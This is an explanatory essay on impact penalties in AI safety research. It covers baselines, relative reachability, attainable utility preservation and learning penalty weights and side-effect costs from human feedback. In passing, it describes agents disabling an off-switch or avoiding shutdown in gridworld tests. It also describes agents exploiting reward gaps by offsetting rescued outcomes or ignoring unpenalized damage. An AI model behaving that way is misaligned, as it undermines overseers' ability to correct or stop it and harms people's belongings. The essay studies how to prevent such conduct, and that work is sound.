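# Does learning a side-effect penalty from human feedback bring value learning back?

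## Impact penalties and the hope of doing without human values

An impact penalty is a quantity that the designer of an AI agent subtracts from the agent's reward to discourage it from damaging things that aren't part of its task. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and gradually learns the behaviour that collects the most reward. The designer writes the rule that produces those numbers. The part of the rule that covers the task itself, called the task reward, usually leaves out much of what people care about.

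A side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. Some side effects are welcome, many do not matter, and those that people mind are called negative. Impact penalties attracted researchers partly because penalizing change in general might limit negative side effects even if the agent had no information about what people mind. But many later methods fit some of the penalty's parameters, or the whole penalty, to data from people, which puts that advantage in doubt.

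### Why an agent ignores what its reward leaves out

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that starts in a house and has to go to the shop. It must open the door to get out, and the wind will then knock over a vase inside unless the agent stops to close the door.

Suppose the reward pays 10 points for reaching the shop and takes off 1 point for every action. Opening the door and walking to the shop takes two actions and earns 8 points. Closing the door on the way adds a third action and leaves 7. The agent will leave the door open because that maximizes its reward, which doesn't include the vase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of accident risks in machine learning, makes the general point that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no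 weight to the others, so an agent that pursues it may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage.

The designer can add a penalty for damaging the vase, but a house contains many such hazards, and the designer might not think to list them all. Amodei and colleagues also mention shorted electrical sockets and damaged walls. The difficulty resembles the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged.

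*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of tests for the gap between reward and intention. A gridworld is a small simulated board on which the agent moves one cell at a time. Each board has a reward that the agent receives and a separate "performance function", hidden from the agent, that scores what the designers wanted. On the board for side effects, the agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 per step, and a box stands in its way. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can push it back from there. The performance function subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. The researchers tested two standard learning agents, which both learned to collect the reward quite well but did badly on the performance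 function wherever the two differed. The researchers had expected this because neither agent had any mechanism for handling the problem.

### The penalty formula

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most of the published proposals in a single form ("impact regularizer" is another name for an impact penalty). Put simply, it is:

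total reward = task reward − λ × impact

The parts do the following work.

- The task reward is whatever the designer wrote down, including any particular side effects the designer did think of.
- Impact is a number for how far the present state of the world deviates from some state of comparison. The rule that computes it is the deviation measure, or impact measure.
- The state of comparison is the baseline, for example the state in which the agent found the world.
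- λ (lambda) is the penalty weight. It multiplies the whole penalty and so fixes how much task reward one unit of impact is worth.

In the door example, if the shopping trip counts as one unit of change and the broken vase as another, leaving the door open scores 8 − 2λ, closing it scores 7 − λ, and staying at home scores 0. The agent still lets the vase break if λ is below 1, never goes out if λ is above 7, and goes shopping and closes the door if λ is in between.

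The penalty therefore discourages side effects without forbidding them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, preferred a penalty to a ban because some jobs require irreversible change. An agent cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a rule that it must always be able to restore the starting state would forbid the omelette, however much anyone wanted it. With a suitable penalty, the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds gained by walking through a vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

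A penalty on change in general does not obviously track what people mind. The usual justification is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large disturbance is more likely to hurt than help. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat the penalty as a rough approximation of the part of the reward that the designer left out.

### What the agent's changes are measured against

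The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it causes problems as soon as anything other than the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this in 2018 with a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, nobody can restore the starting state. An agent penalized for every departure from that state therefore has a reason to take the dish off the belt, even though its task is only to cross the room. This fault is called interference.

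A second choice is the inaction baseline, the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal. But suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of the belt, and the agent is rewarded for rescuing it. The vase would have broken had the agent done nothing, so it counts as impact for as long as it stays intact. To avoid that penalty, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, a fault known as offsetting.

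To remove that incentive, *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) compared each action with doing nothing at that one step. Under this stepwise inaction baseline, the agent is penalized for the rescue once and gains nothing by undoing it. Because some effects are delayed, the agent must also simulate what would follow from each choice if it then did nothing more. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues pointed out a weakness in this approach, which the house with the open door illustrates. When the agent opens the door, it predicts the broken vase in simulation and is penalized for it immediately. From the next step on, the open door is part of the default, so closing it does not reduce the agent's penalty. They recommended returning to an inaction baseline that runs from the beginning of the task. Lindner and colleagues add that doing nothing is a poor standard for an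 agent driving a car on a motorway.

As Turner and colleagues note, each of the three baselines implies a different assumption about how the environment came to be favourable to the designer's true goal, so none is a neutral fact about the world.

### Two ways of measuring impact

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, penalizes the agent for making states of the world harder or impossible to reach. A state's reachability is 1 if the agent is already there, falls with every step needed to get there, and is 0 if there is no route. For every possible state, the measure takes the reachability from the baseline, subtracts the reachability from the present state, and counts any gain as zero. It then averages the results over all states. Breaking a vase cuts off every state in which that vase is intact, and breaking a hundred cuts off many more. An older measure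 tested only whether the agent could get back to the baseline. It reached its maximum at the first irreversible act, so breaking more vases added no penalty. It also failed on the board with the box, where it gave the harmless push to the right the same penalty as the push into the corner. After the push to the right, the agent can return the box to its place only by ending up on the other side of it, so it can't restore the exact earlier state. Relative reachability gives the push into the corner a larger penalty, because a box in a corner rules out more states. Every state has the same weight in the average, so nobody has to say which states matter.

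Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, measures change in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent learns how much reward it could collect under each if it pursued only that one from then on. The penalty for an action is the sum of the absolute differences between these values after the action and after doing nothing, divided by the sum of the do-nothing values so that the units cancel. Turner and colleagues penalize increases as well as decreases because they wanted to discourage the agent from avoiding its own shutdown, which would make it better able to pursue almost any goal. In experiments on five small gridworlds, they drew the auxiliary goals at random, thirty by default, and found that as few as five were enough to discourage side effects. They explain this by the tendency of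 the ability to achieve one goal to go with the ability to achieve others. Spilled paint, for example, hinders every goal that needs a clean floor, probably including the goal the designer should have written. The basic version failed on one board, where the agent could disable its off-switch, because the consequences came a step too late for a one-step comparison to measure them in full.

These results come from toy worlds, but the agents behaved with some care even though the random goals carried no information about what the designer wanted.

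### Value-agnostic and value-laden measures

In 2018 Alex Turner, the first author of *Conservative Agency*, listed properties that an impact measure should have before anyone relies on it to restrain a powerful agent. One was that the measure should be value-agnostic, meaning that a machine can compute it without information about what humans want. His example was the share of initially accessible states that remain accessible. He contrasted this with a neural network that takes two states of the world and outputs a score for how much "bad change" there is between them.

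The second kind of measure is value-laden. Turner took the term from *Value-laden*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on getting AI to do what people intend. A category is value-laden if an agent could not reliably tell what belongs in it without a lot of complicated information about human goals and how to apply them. The entry gives the example of a cure for cancer that also raises the patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5 per cent, which probably matters little. The same rise in serotonin might alter the patient's emotional life. An agent could use biology to predict both changes, but not to decide which of them is important.

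Value learning is the attempt to infer from human data what people want, so that an agent can act on it. It is hard partly because training examples don't cover every case. Programmers might train a system on many examples of "person" and never include a cryonically frozen brain, which on many physical measures is closer to a rock than to any person in the training data. Whether the system should protect the brain depends on considerations that played no part in the earlier examples.

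Impact measures offered a way round this. "Bad impact" takes a long description because its boundary is irregular, but "any impact" might be simpler to specify because it includes everything people care about along with much that they don't. *Low impact*, a companion entry, expresses the hope that reducing side effects has a simple core that an agent could learn with a manageable amount of training. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) review the subject and restate this hope, saying that low impact should be an easier objective to give an agent than the full range of human values.

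*Low impact* also describes how the simplicity could be lost. Suppose the task is to paint all cars pink. People will then notice that their cars are pink, and nobody wants an agent that prevents them from noticing. But if the designer exempts all further consequences of the finished job from the penalty, the exemption also covers pink paint made of tiny self-replicating machines. If the only way to separate these cases is to label one acceptable and the other bad, the agent needs the value-laden distinction again, and the reason for preferring low impact to "low badness" is gone.

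Turner wanted values kept out of the measure because value learning might fail, and because a measure that reliably recognised bad change would already be a suitable goal for an aligned agent. In July 2020 he added a note disowning his list as a way of grading measures and referring readers to *Reframing Impact*, his later series of essays. There he presents an impact measure as a safeguard that might work on an agent with an imperfect objective "without assuming anything about the objective". The terms remain useful without the list, although Krakovna, in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), doubted that any measure could be both value-agnostic and useful.

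### The two proposals of 2016

Amodei and colleagues described both a hand-written penalty and one that draws on human data in 2016, before relative reachability or attainable utility preservation existed. Later researchers therefore did not introduce human data into an approach that had been purely hand-written.

Under the heading "Define an Impact Regularizer", "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests penalising change to the environment with a formula, or giving the agent a limited budget of impact. The penalty could measure distance from the initial state, but the agent would then resist changes made by anyone else. It could instead measure the difference from what would happen under a passive policy, but an agent carrying a heavy box is not being passive if it suddenly stops. The result might also depend heavily on how the designer represents the world, since a spinning fan can be described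 as either a constant object or a constantly changing one.

The next entry, "Learn an Impact Regularizer", proposes to train a general penalty over many tasks. Amodei and colleagues expected the penalty to carry over to new tasks better than the rest of what an agent learns, because side effects may be more alike from task to task than goals are. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, and a factory control robot should avoid knocking over similar objects. This is a reason to learn the penalty separately instead of just training an agent on many tasks without singling out side effects. If the side-effect component has its own parameters, a designer can keep it and replace only the task component. A penalty shown to be safe on one task might also be easier to certify for the next.

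"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" presents learning an impact penalty as more flexible than defining one, but does not specify where the training signal would come from. A remark in the same list of approaches bears on that question: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." The paper's underlying aim is to prevent harm to other people's interests, and change in general is only a stand-in for that harm.

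Later work has drawn the signal from people. By 2021 Lindner and colleagues could cite methods that ask a human overseer which features of the world the agent may alter, and one that infers what people care about from how they have already arranged their surroundings. In the door example, this means asking the householder how much the vase matters, or inferring it from the fact that the vase is still standing. This will probably make the agent close the door more reliably. But the penalty was first attractive because nobody needed to tell the agent about the vase, and it is unclear how much of that hope remains if people now supply the penalty's numbers.

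## Learning one number: the weight on the whole penalty

The least a designer can learn from people is λ, the penalty weight. The designer still chooses the impact measure and the baseline, and people supply only the rate at which the agent trades impact against task reward. They can state this rate directly or imply it through the delay they will accept, the damage they will allow, or the choices they make.

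### Setting λ by hand

When an agent has several objectives, a designer usually gives each a weight and adds them up. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, call this the most common method when the user's preferences are known in advance. The agent receives a single reward, so standard learning algorithms work unchanged. But the weights are hard to choose when the objectives lack comparable units, as with money, time and carbon emissions.

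Designers can try several weights and keep the best. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) did this in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* for a version of relative reachability that they used as a comparison. They tested weights from 0.1 to 0.9 in simulated box-pushing and driving tasks and kept 0.8, which gave the best trade-off in training. As in several other systems, a model trained on feedback supplied the size of each side effect, and the researchers set only the weight by hand. The agent performed poorly however much feedback the model received. It did much better with a perfect model of the side effects, and sometimes came close to an agent that knew them all in advance. Tuning the weight evidently did not make up for a poor measure of impact. But the researchers had altered relative reachability to suit their setting, so the result is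 weak evidence about the original method.

Turner proposed a more cautious search, which starts with a high λ and lowers it until the agent does something useful. In the door example, the designer can stop when λ drops just below 7, because the agent then goes to the shop and closes the door on the way. The designer only needs to recognise useful work, so nobody has to assign a value to the vase. The steps must be small, since a designer who goes straight from 8 to 0.5 gets an agent that lets the vase break.

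Even with small steps, the first useful plan may be a damaging one. An agent prefers a plan to doing nothing once λ is lower than the plan's task reward divided by its impact, so as λ falls, the plan with the highest ratio becomes worthwhile first. Suppose one plan earns 10 points with an impact of 2, and another earns 30 with an impact of 5. The more damaging plan becomes worthwhile just below a λ of 6, and the milder one just below 5. The more damaging plan still scores higher at every λ below 5.

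### Slack as an allowance of lost performance

People may find it easier to say how much delay they would accept than how much a unit of impact should count. Slack is the largest loss of task performance that a person allows in order to reduce side effects. Saisubramanian and her colleagues used it in 2020 in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*. Their 2022 paper illustrates it with a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. The designer's model of the room leaves out the effect of pushing a box over a rug, so the robot dirties the rug. The owner would probably accept a slightly longer route to keep the rug clean, but might prefer some dirt if the detour took ten times as long.

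The robot handles this by ranking its two objectives. It works out the best task performance it can expect, then considers only the plans whose expected performance falls short of that by no more than the slack. From these it picks the plan with the smallest side-effect penalty. Because it never adds the two quantities, pushing time and the cost of cleaning a rug can stay in their own units. The owner also gets a bound on how much expected performance the robot will give up to avoid side effects, which a weighted sum may not provide.

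Slack can also select compromises that no λ would select. Suppose the quickest route through a storeroom breaks ten cups, a route 6 steps longer breaks five, and a route 10 steps longer breaks none. If each step costs 1 and each cup counts as one unit of impact, the added costs are:

| Route | Extra steps | Cups broken | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest | 0 | 10 | 10λ |
| Middle | 6 | 5 | 6 + 5λ |
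| Longest | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The middle route beats the quickest only if λ is above 1.2, and beats the longest only if λ is below 0.8. No λ can therefore select the middle route, but a slack of 7 steps does. Tercan and Prabhu note more generally that a weighted sum can reach only some of the plans that no other plan beats in every respect.

A drawback of slack is that the agent will use all of it for even a tiny reduction in side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the case of an agent that avoids side effects completely by giving up half of its expected task reward. Had it given up only a quarter, it would have incurred a penalty of 3. Many users would not think avoiding that penalty worth another quarter of the reward. A weight would let the agent make that comparison, because λ sets how much reward it should give up to avoid each unit of penalty, whereas slack only limits how much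 it may give up in total.

The same paper gives a procedure for calculating the minimum slack needed to avoid side effects completely. The agent solves the task as usual, then removes every action that has a side effect and solves it again. The difference in expected reward is the minimum slack. If the shortest path takes 20 steps and the shortest path that avoids the rug takes 24, the slack is 4 steps. If no path remains, the procedure returns infinity.

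This calculation requires knowing which actions have side effects, but not what the owner would tolerate. The owner still has to decide whether a clean rug is worth 4 steps. Saisubramanian and colleagues let the user set the slack when the calculated figure is more than the user would accept, or when the agent cannot avoid all side effects. In their tests with unavoidable side effects, they set it at 15 per cent of the expected task cost, because the calculated values in other problems had typically been within that range. When they varied the slack between 40 and 100 per cent of the calculated value, more slack tended to reduce the penalty for side effects, while the cost of the task changed only slightly. The tests used small simulated worlds in which the researchers or the procedure, rather than an actual user, chose the slack.

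Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024) later applied ranked objectives to teams of agents in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, and again took the slack as given. In studies with human subjects, Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein (2021) found that users were generally willing to make minor changes to their surroundings to limit side effects. Someone who will roll up a rug for a robot is evidently willing to go to some trouble, but we can't infer from this how long a delay they would accept.

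The figure a person gives is also hard to use for a mathematical reason. The method that Saisubramanian and colleagues adopted applies the slack one decision at a time. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, and each decision may give up at most (1 − γ) × slack, so that the discounted losses over an endless run add up to at most the slack. With γ at 0.95, as in their experiments, a slack of 5 steps allows a loss of only 0.25 per decision. A single choice that adds 4 steps will usually exceed that allowance, though it is within the 5-step slack. Tercan and Prabhu observe that slacks small enough to keep the theoretical guarantee are generally too small to reflect what users want. Larger slacks lose the guarantee but can still be useful in practice.

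### A limit on impact and a multiplier to enforce it

Slack is relative to the best the agent could do. In Tercan and Prabhu's example, a traveller who accepts a trip up to 20 per cent longer than the fastest possible one sets a slack, while one who must arrive within 30 minutes sets a fixed threshold. A designer can also set a fixed threshold for impact and let training find the λ that keeps the agent within it.

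The tool for this is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on a constraint that the training process adjusts as it goes along. For a limit on impact, the adjustment is:

new λ = old λ + η × (measured impact − limit)

Here η is a small step size, and λ is set to zero if the update would make it negative. When the agent causes more impact than the limit, λ rises, and the same impact brings a larger penalty in the next round of training. When the agent is under the limit, λ falls. λ settles where impact just meets the limit, or at zero if the agent would stay under the limit without a penalty. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) uses an update of this form to protect an agent's more important objectives while the agent improves on the less important ones.

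In this method a person chooses the limit, and training sets λ. Suppose an owner allows no broken vases. In a house where walking round the vase adds 4 steps, λ must rise past 4 before the agent takes the detour. In a narrower house where the detour adds 40 steps, λ must rise past 40. The owner set the same limit in both houses, so the difference in λ reflects the floor plan, not how much the owner values the vase.

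Dai and colleagues applied the technique to language models in 2023 with Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The designer sets a limit on a measured cost, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit during training.

To choose a sensible limit, the designer needs some idea of what the agent can achieve. If every route to the shop breaks something, a limit of zero breakages pushes λ up until the agent stays at home. Skalse and colleagues designed their method partly to avoid needing this knowledge in advance. When the method is applied to safety, the agent first finds the safest behaviour it can, then does the task as well as possible while giving up at most a very small amount of that safety. This removes the limit but reverses Saisubramanian and colleagues' order of priority. An agent that ranks low impact first will accept a large loss on the task for a slight reduction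 in impact.

Skalse and colleagues also note that their method leads to safe behaviour at the end of training but does not guarantee it during training. The same is true of any multiplier that starts low, since it rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. In Turner's search, by contrast, the agent is most cautious at the start.

### Fitting λ to people's choices

A designer can also infer λ from what people accept and refuse. Suppose each step costs the agent 1 point, and each irreversible change counts as one unit of impact. A householder rejects a shortcut that saves 4 steps but breaks a vase. If λ describes this person's preferences, the penalty must outweigh the saving, so λ is above 4. The householder then accepts a shortcut that saves 6 steps but crushes a paper cup, which puts λ below 6. After two answers, the designer can set λ to 5, and the agent will make the same choices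 as the householder.

The figure of 5 has meaning only with this particular task reward and impact measure. If the designer doubles the penalty for a step to 2 points, the first shortcut saves 8 points and the second saves 12, so λ must now lie between 8 and 12, even though the householder's preferences haven't changed. Their answers establish only that avoiding one irreversible change is worth between 4 and 6 steps. Halving every impact score would also double the λ that fits. A designer therefore can't transfer the householder's preferences to an agent with a different task reward or impact measure by copying the number 5.

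The householder next accepts a shortcut that saves 2 steps but kicks over a bucket of dirty water. The water can't be recovered, so this counts as another irreversible change with an impact of 1, and accepting it implies a λ below 2. The answer about the vase implied a λ above 4, so no single λ fits all three answers. The householder is still consistent, because they care about the vase and not about the dirty water.

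A fitting procedure may not reveal the conflict. Such procedures often assume that choices are noisy, because people make mistakes. One common model gives the probability that a person accepts a shortcut as 1/(1 + e^−(s − λ)), where s is the number of points saved, so acceptance becomes more likely the further s exceeds λ. The three answers are most probable when λ is about 2.9. An agent with that λ breaks the vase to save 4 steps and takes 2 extra steps to walk round the dirty water, so it gets two of the three cases wrong. Asking the householder the same questions again would not help, because the error comes from assuming that all three changes are equally bad.

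### Armstrong's bucket of water

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, used the example of a robot crossing a shallow pool to question whether an impact measure can do without human preferences. A bucket at the edge of the pool holds water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The robot's fastest way across is to run through the pool, kicking the bucket into it.

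Whether the robot can undo this depends on what people care about. If they want roughly the same quantity of water, it can refill the bucket from the pool. Restoring the exact balance of salts would take a lot of work, and recovering the same molecules would be impossible. The bucket might hold ordinary water, water prepared for an industrial process, or the last bath water of somebody's late husband. Armstrong argued that always going round the bucket doesn't solve the problem, because nearly every action destroys something that some possible goal would value, and an agent that avoided all such losses would never act. In his view, only human preferences distinguish the cases where kicking the bucket is fine or necessary from those where the robot must leave it alone.

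In the discussion below the post, Turner replied that this was the wrong way to frame the problem. He wanted an impact measure to stop an agent from taking away people's power to get what they want, and he saw no real risk in an agent that left the bucket standing. Armstrong agreed about the example, but not about cases where people need the robot to kick it.

A commenter who signs as Vika, apparently Victoria Krakovna of the relative reachability papers, distinguished between the relative and absolute value of the bucket's contents. Relative value is how much the contents matter compared with the robot's goal, and the penalty weight λ can represent it. If the robot is on its way to put out a fire at the other end of the pool, the designer sets a low λ, and the robot will kick the bucket in to get there sooner. Absolute value is how much the contents matter in themselves. Vika proposed to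 represent it with weights on the states that the agent could still reach, or on the auxiliary goals it tries to keep attainable. Armstrong accepted the point about relative value and agreed with her broader view that an impact measure need not be value-agnostic.

The householder's answers show why both are needed. In a fire, the designer can lower λ to 1. The agent will then kick over the bucket or break the vase to save 2 steps, and the householder would probably forgive the broken vase. On an ordinary day the householder wants the vase spared and the dirty water ignored. No change to λ achieves that, because λ scales every penalty together. With λ at 1, separate penalties of 5 for the vase, 3 for the cup and 1 for the dirty water reproduce all three answers.

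The extra weights need not all come from people. Another commenter, Michael Cohen, pointed out that attainable utility preservation might already penalize the loss of some buckets more than others. For most goals that use a salt mixture, losing it is about as bad as having to make it again, so an expensive mixture should incur a larger penalty than a cheap one. This would probably protect the industrial water, but it would not protect the bath water, which is useless for almost every goal except the grieving person's. Armstrong made a similar point in reply to a different proposal, which measured significance by an action's physical consequences. He wrote that for some purposes any liquid will do as a replacement, but for the bath water any change is irreversible.

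### What a fitted λ reveals about a person

A fitted λ measures how much task performance a person would give up, on one task, to avoid a typical unit of whatever the designer chose to measure. It depends on the urgency of the task as much as on the person's attachment to their belongings, so a λ fitted to shopping trips can't be relied on in a fire. It also contains almost no information about which things the person values. Two householders might both have a λ of 5, though one cares most about the vase and the other about the bath water, and the agent would treat their homes identically. In this narrow sense, learning λ does not bring value learning back, because a few answers are enough to estimate it and the impact measure still has to determine which changes count and by how much.

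A single positive λ cannot express some preferences, such as approval of a side effect, however many questions the designer asks. If the agent happens to clear a blocked drain on its way to the shop, and the impact measure registers the change, the agent is penalized even though everyone is pleased. Saisubramanian and colleagues raise this objection to relative reachability, which may penalize welcome side effects because it ignores human preferences.

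The penalty also can't express an absolute prohibition, because with any finite λ, a large enough task reward will outweigh any given amount of impact. Skalse and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics, which rank some objectives strictly above others. In general, there is no straightforward way to write that ranking as a single reward without sometimes giving the agent a reason to put the lesser objective first. So if someone who would never trade a person's safety for a faster delivery rejects every such shortcut in a questionnaire, their answers will raise the lower bound on λ only as far as the largest saving the questionnaire offered.

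## Learning the cost of each side effect from direct feedback

The householder's vase and the dirty water need separate penalties, and the most direct way to learn them is to ask people about particular actions. A person can approve or reject an action, correct it, rank it against another, or say how much damage it did. Few of these answers are numbers, so the designer needs a rule for turning them into penalties, and much of what the agent avoids depends on that rule.

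The result is a learned penalty function, a model that is fitted to human data and assigns a penalty to any state and action. It doesn't need a fixed measure of impact. The agent penalizes breaking a vase only because somebody objected to it, without calculating how many states the breakage makes unreachable.

### Adding a penalty without touching the task

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), by Sandhya Saisubramanian, Ece Kamar and Shlomo Zilberstein, describes an early method of this kind, which they expanded in their 2022 journal article about the robot and the rug. The method is meant for an agent whose side effects are discovered after it has been deployed. The designer could rewrite the agent's reward, but that might break behavior that already works. For instance, a self-driving car may run on a model that engineers have tested at length for yielding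 to pedestrians. After a rewrite, the car would probably have to stay off the road until it passed those tests again. The method therefore leaves the task reward unchanged and has the agent learn the penalty as a second reward function.

The agent first collects feedback on its actions. It then trains a model on that feedback to predict the penalty in situations that nobody has commented on. Finally, it plans again and makes the predicted penalty as small as the slack allows. With these predictions, the owner has to give much less feedback. For example, if the agent's description of each state includes the type of floor, it can apply an objection about one patch of rug to every other rug in the house.

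The method is for damage that a particular action causes immediately and every time, and that is unwelcome but not dangerous. It doesn't cover the house with the open door, because the wind breaks the vase only after the agent has moved on. It also can't express damage that builds up over many actions, because it gives each action in each state its own penalty and adds the penalties up. For example, one walk across a lawn may do no harm, while the fiftieth leaves a bare track.

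### How an answer becomes a penalty

In the ideal case, the agent picks a state and an action at random, and a person replies with the exact penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect such replies, so they also studied formats in which the person only shows which actions are acceptable. The agent records a penalty of zero for acceptable actions and a fixed penalty, k, for the others, which the researchers set to the largest penalty in the problem.

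| Feedback | What the person does | What the agent records |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval | Rejects every action that has a side effect | k for each rejected action, 0 for the rest |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only actions with severe side effects | k for severe damage, 0 for mild damage |
| Correction | Watches the agent, stops it and names a better action | 0 for the named action, k for every other action in that state |
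| Demonstration | Performs the whole task | k wherever the agent's own plan differs, 0 where it agrees |

The agent can infer more from an answer than the person meant. Suppose the householder stops the robot in front of the rug and steers it left, though going right would have been just as good. The robot records a penalty of k for going right, the same as for dirtying the rug. A demonstration causes the same mistake whenever the person does something one way out of habit and the robot could harmlessly have done it another way.

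Approvals lose information about how severe a side effect is. Suppose every route to the shop damages something. One route crushes three paper cups, another breaks two vases, and the householder would set the penalty at 5 points for each cup and 10 for each vase. The total penalty is then 15 points for the cups and 20 for the vases, so the agent should crush the cups. Under strict approval, the householder rejects crushing any cup or breaking any vase, and the agent records 10 points for each. The total is now 30 for the cups and still 20 for the vases, so the agent breaks the vases. Under lenient approval, crushing cups carries no penalty and the agent makes the right choice, but it will also crush cups when it could easily have walked round them.

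Saisubramanian and colleagues compared the formats in two simulated tasks, each with five layouts on a 15-by-15 grid. In one, the agent pushed a box across floors where it could do mild or severe damage. In the other, it drove through a town with puddles. Driving through a puddle at high speed caused mild damage, or severe damage if there was a pedestrian nearby to splash. Mild damage carried a penalty of 5 and severe damage 10. An oracle, meaning a source of correct answers, replaced the person and answered up to 7,000 queries.

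Corrections needed the fewest answers to reduce the damage. Exact penalties and strict approval both reduced it greatly after 500 queries. Lenient approval did worse because the agent never learned about mild damage. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but even a large number did not always minimize the damage, because the agent learned nothing about places the demonstrator had not visited. On floors arranged so that the agent could not avoid all damage, strict approval had the fault shown in the cups and vases example, because the agent could not tell which damage was worse.

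The feedback format also affects which situations the agent learns about. Random queries covered most of the possible situations, while other methods concentrated on those the agent would meet on its usual route. In one variant, the agent explored a simulator that returned a penalty after each harmful action. It learned mainly about the area around its usual route, which was often sufficient because it spent most of its time there. The owner doesn't have to answer questions in this variant, but somebody still has to write the penalties into the simulator.

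### Letting the agent choose the question

Because the formats have different weaknesses, *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents an agent that chooses both what to ask about and how to ask. The paper also adds several new formats. The person can pick the safer of two actions, or say whether the damage from a rejected or corrected action is mild or severe. The agent can also track the person's gaze and treat actions whose outcomes match it as acceptable.

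The agent starts by assuming that none of its actions has side effects. It then repeats the following steps until its question budget runs out.

1. It sorts the states into clusters with similar features, because side effects usually depend on features such as the type of floor.
2. It picks states to ask about, at least one from each cluster and more from the clusters where its model was most wrong. To find these, it compares the labels from the latest feedback with what the model predicted before receiving them. A comparison with the retrained model would show only how well the agent had absorbed the answers.
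3. It chooses one format for the whole batch. The choice depends on how likely the person is to answer in that format, how much effort an answer takes, and how well the model has fitted earlier feedback of that kind. Formats that the agent has seldom used get a bonus.
4. It turns the answers into labels. An acceptable action gets the label "no side effect". An unacceptable one gets the label "severe", unless the person has said that the damage is mild.
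5. It trains a classifier on all the labels so far and uses it to predict a label for every action in every state. It converts these into penalties of 0 for no side effect, 5 for a mild one and 10 for a severe one.

The agent compares labels with predictions using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For each state, the agent sums p × log(p/q) over the possible actions, where p comes from the feedback and q from the earlier prediction. The sum is zero when the two distributions agree.

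Anand and Saisubramanian assume that the agent already knows how willing the person is to answer in each format and how much effort an answer takes. An expert can supply these figures, or the agent can learn them from earlier interactions with the person.

### The numbers that people do not supply

A person who reports the severity of the damage sorts it into classes. The researchers chose the figures, 5 for mild damage and 10 for severe, and so decided that severe damage is exactly twice as bad. The agent then multiplies the penalty and the task reward by a weight each and adds them together. The researchers set both weights to 1 in every experiment, in effect replacing the slack of the earlier method with a λ of 1.

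These choices determine how long a detour the agent will take to avoid damage. In a task where the agent loses 1 point per move, it will accept a detour of up to ten moves to avoid severe damage and up to five to avoid mild damage. An owner who would accept a twenty-move detour to save a vase cannot convey this in any of the formats, because the most they can do is call the damage severe.

An owner who doesn't mention severity will usually get an agent that is too cautious. If the owner just rejects an action, the agent records severe damage, so a scuffed carpet gets the same penalty as a smashed vase. Rankings can introduce a penalty where there is no damage. When both actions are safe, the owner picks one at random, and the agent labels the other severe. Passing a vase on the left might then be penalized ten points more than passing it on the right, until other answers outweigh this one.

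The researchers tested adaptive querying in four simulated tasks. In the first, a robot crossed a city, where driving over grass counted as mild damage and over grass with puddles as severe. In the second, the vase task, breaking a vase on a carpet was mild and on a hard floor severe. The agent could not avoid all damage in either task. In the third, a robot pushed a box through hazard zones and could prevent damage by wrapping the box first, which lost it 1 point. The fourth was the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road with ten cars, and every collision counted as severe.

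Adaptive querying kept the side-effect penalty as low as the other ways of choosing questions, or lower. One of these rivals chose formats by estimating how reliable the person was in each. The average cost of completing the task was:

| Agent | City | Vases | Box | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores side effects | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 61,661 |
| Rival based on reliability | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 | 71,716.6 |
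| Adaptive querying | 49.2 | 63.0 | 46.2 | 1,726.5 |
| Knows the true penalties | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 | 3,759.8 |

Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that their agent avoided side effects without substantially affecting the task. That seems fair for the box task, where the cost rose by about 16 per cent. In the vase task it rose by 75 per cent, and was higher than for an agent that knew the true penalties. Unnecessary "severe" labels could have made the agent too cautious, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. In Freeway the agent finished much sooner than the one that ignored side effects, presumably because each collision sends the chicken back.

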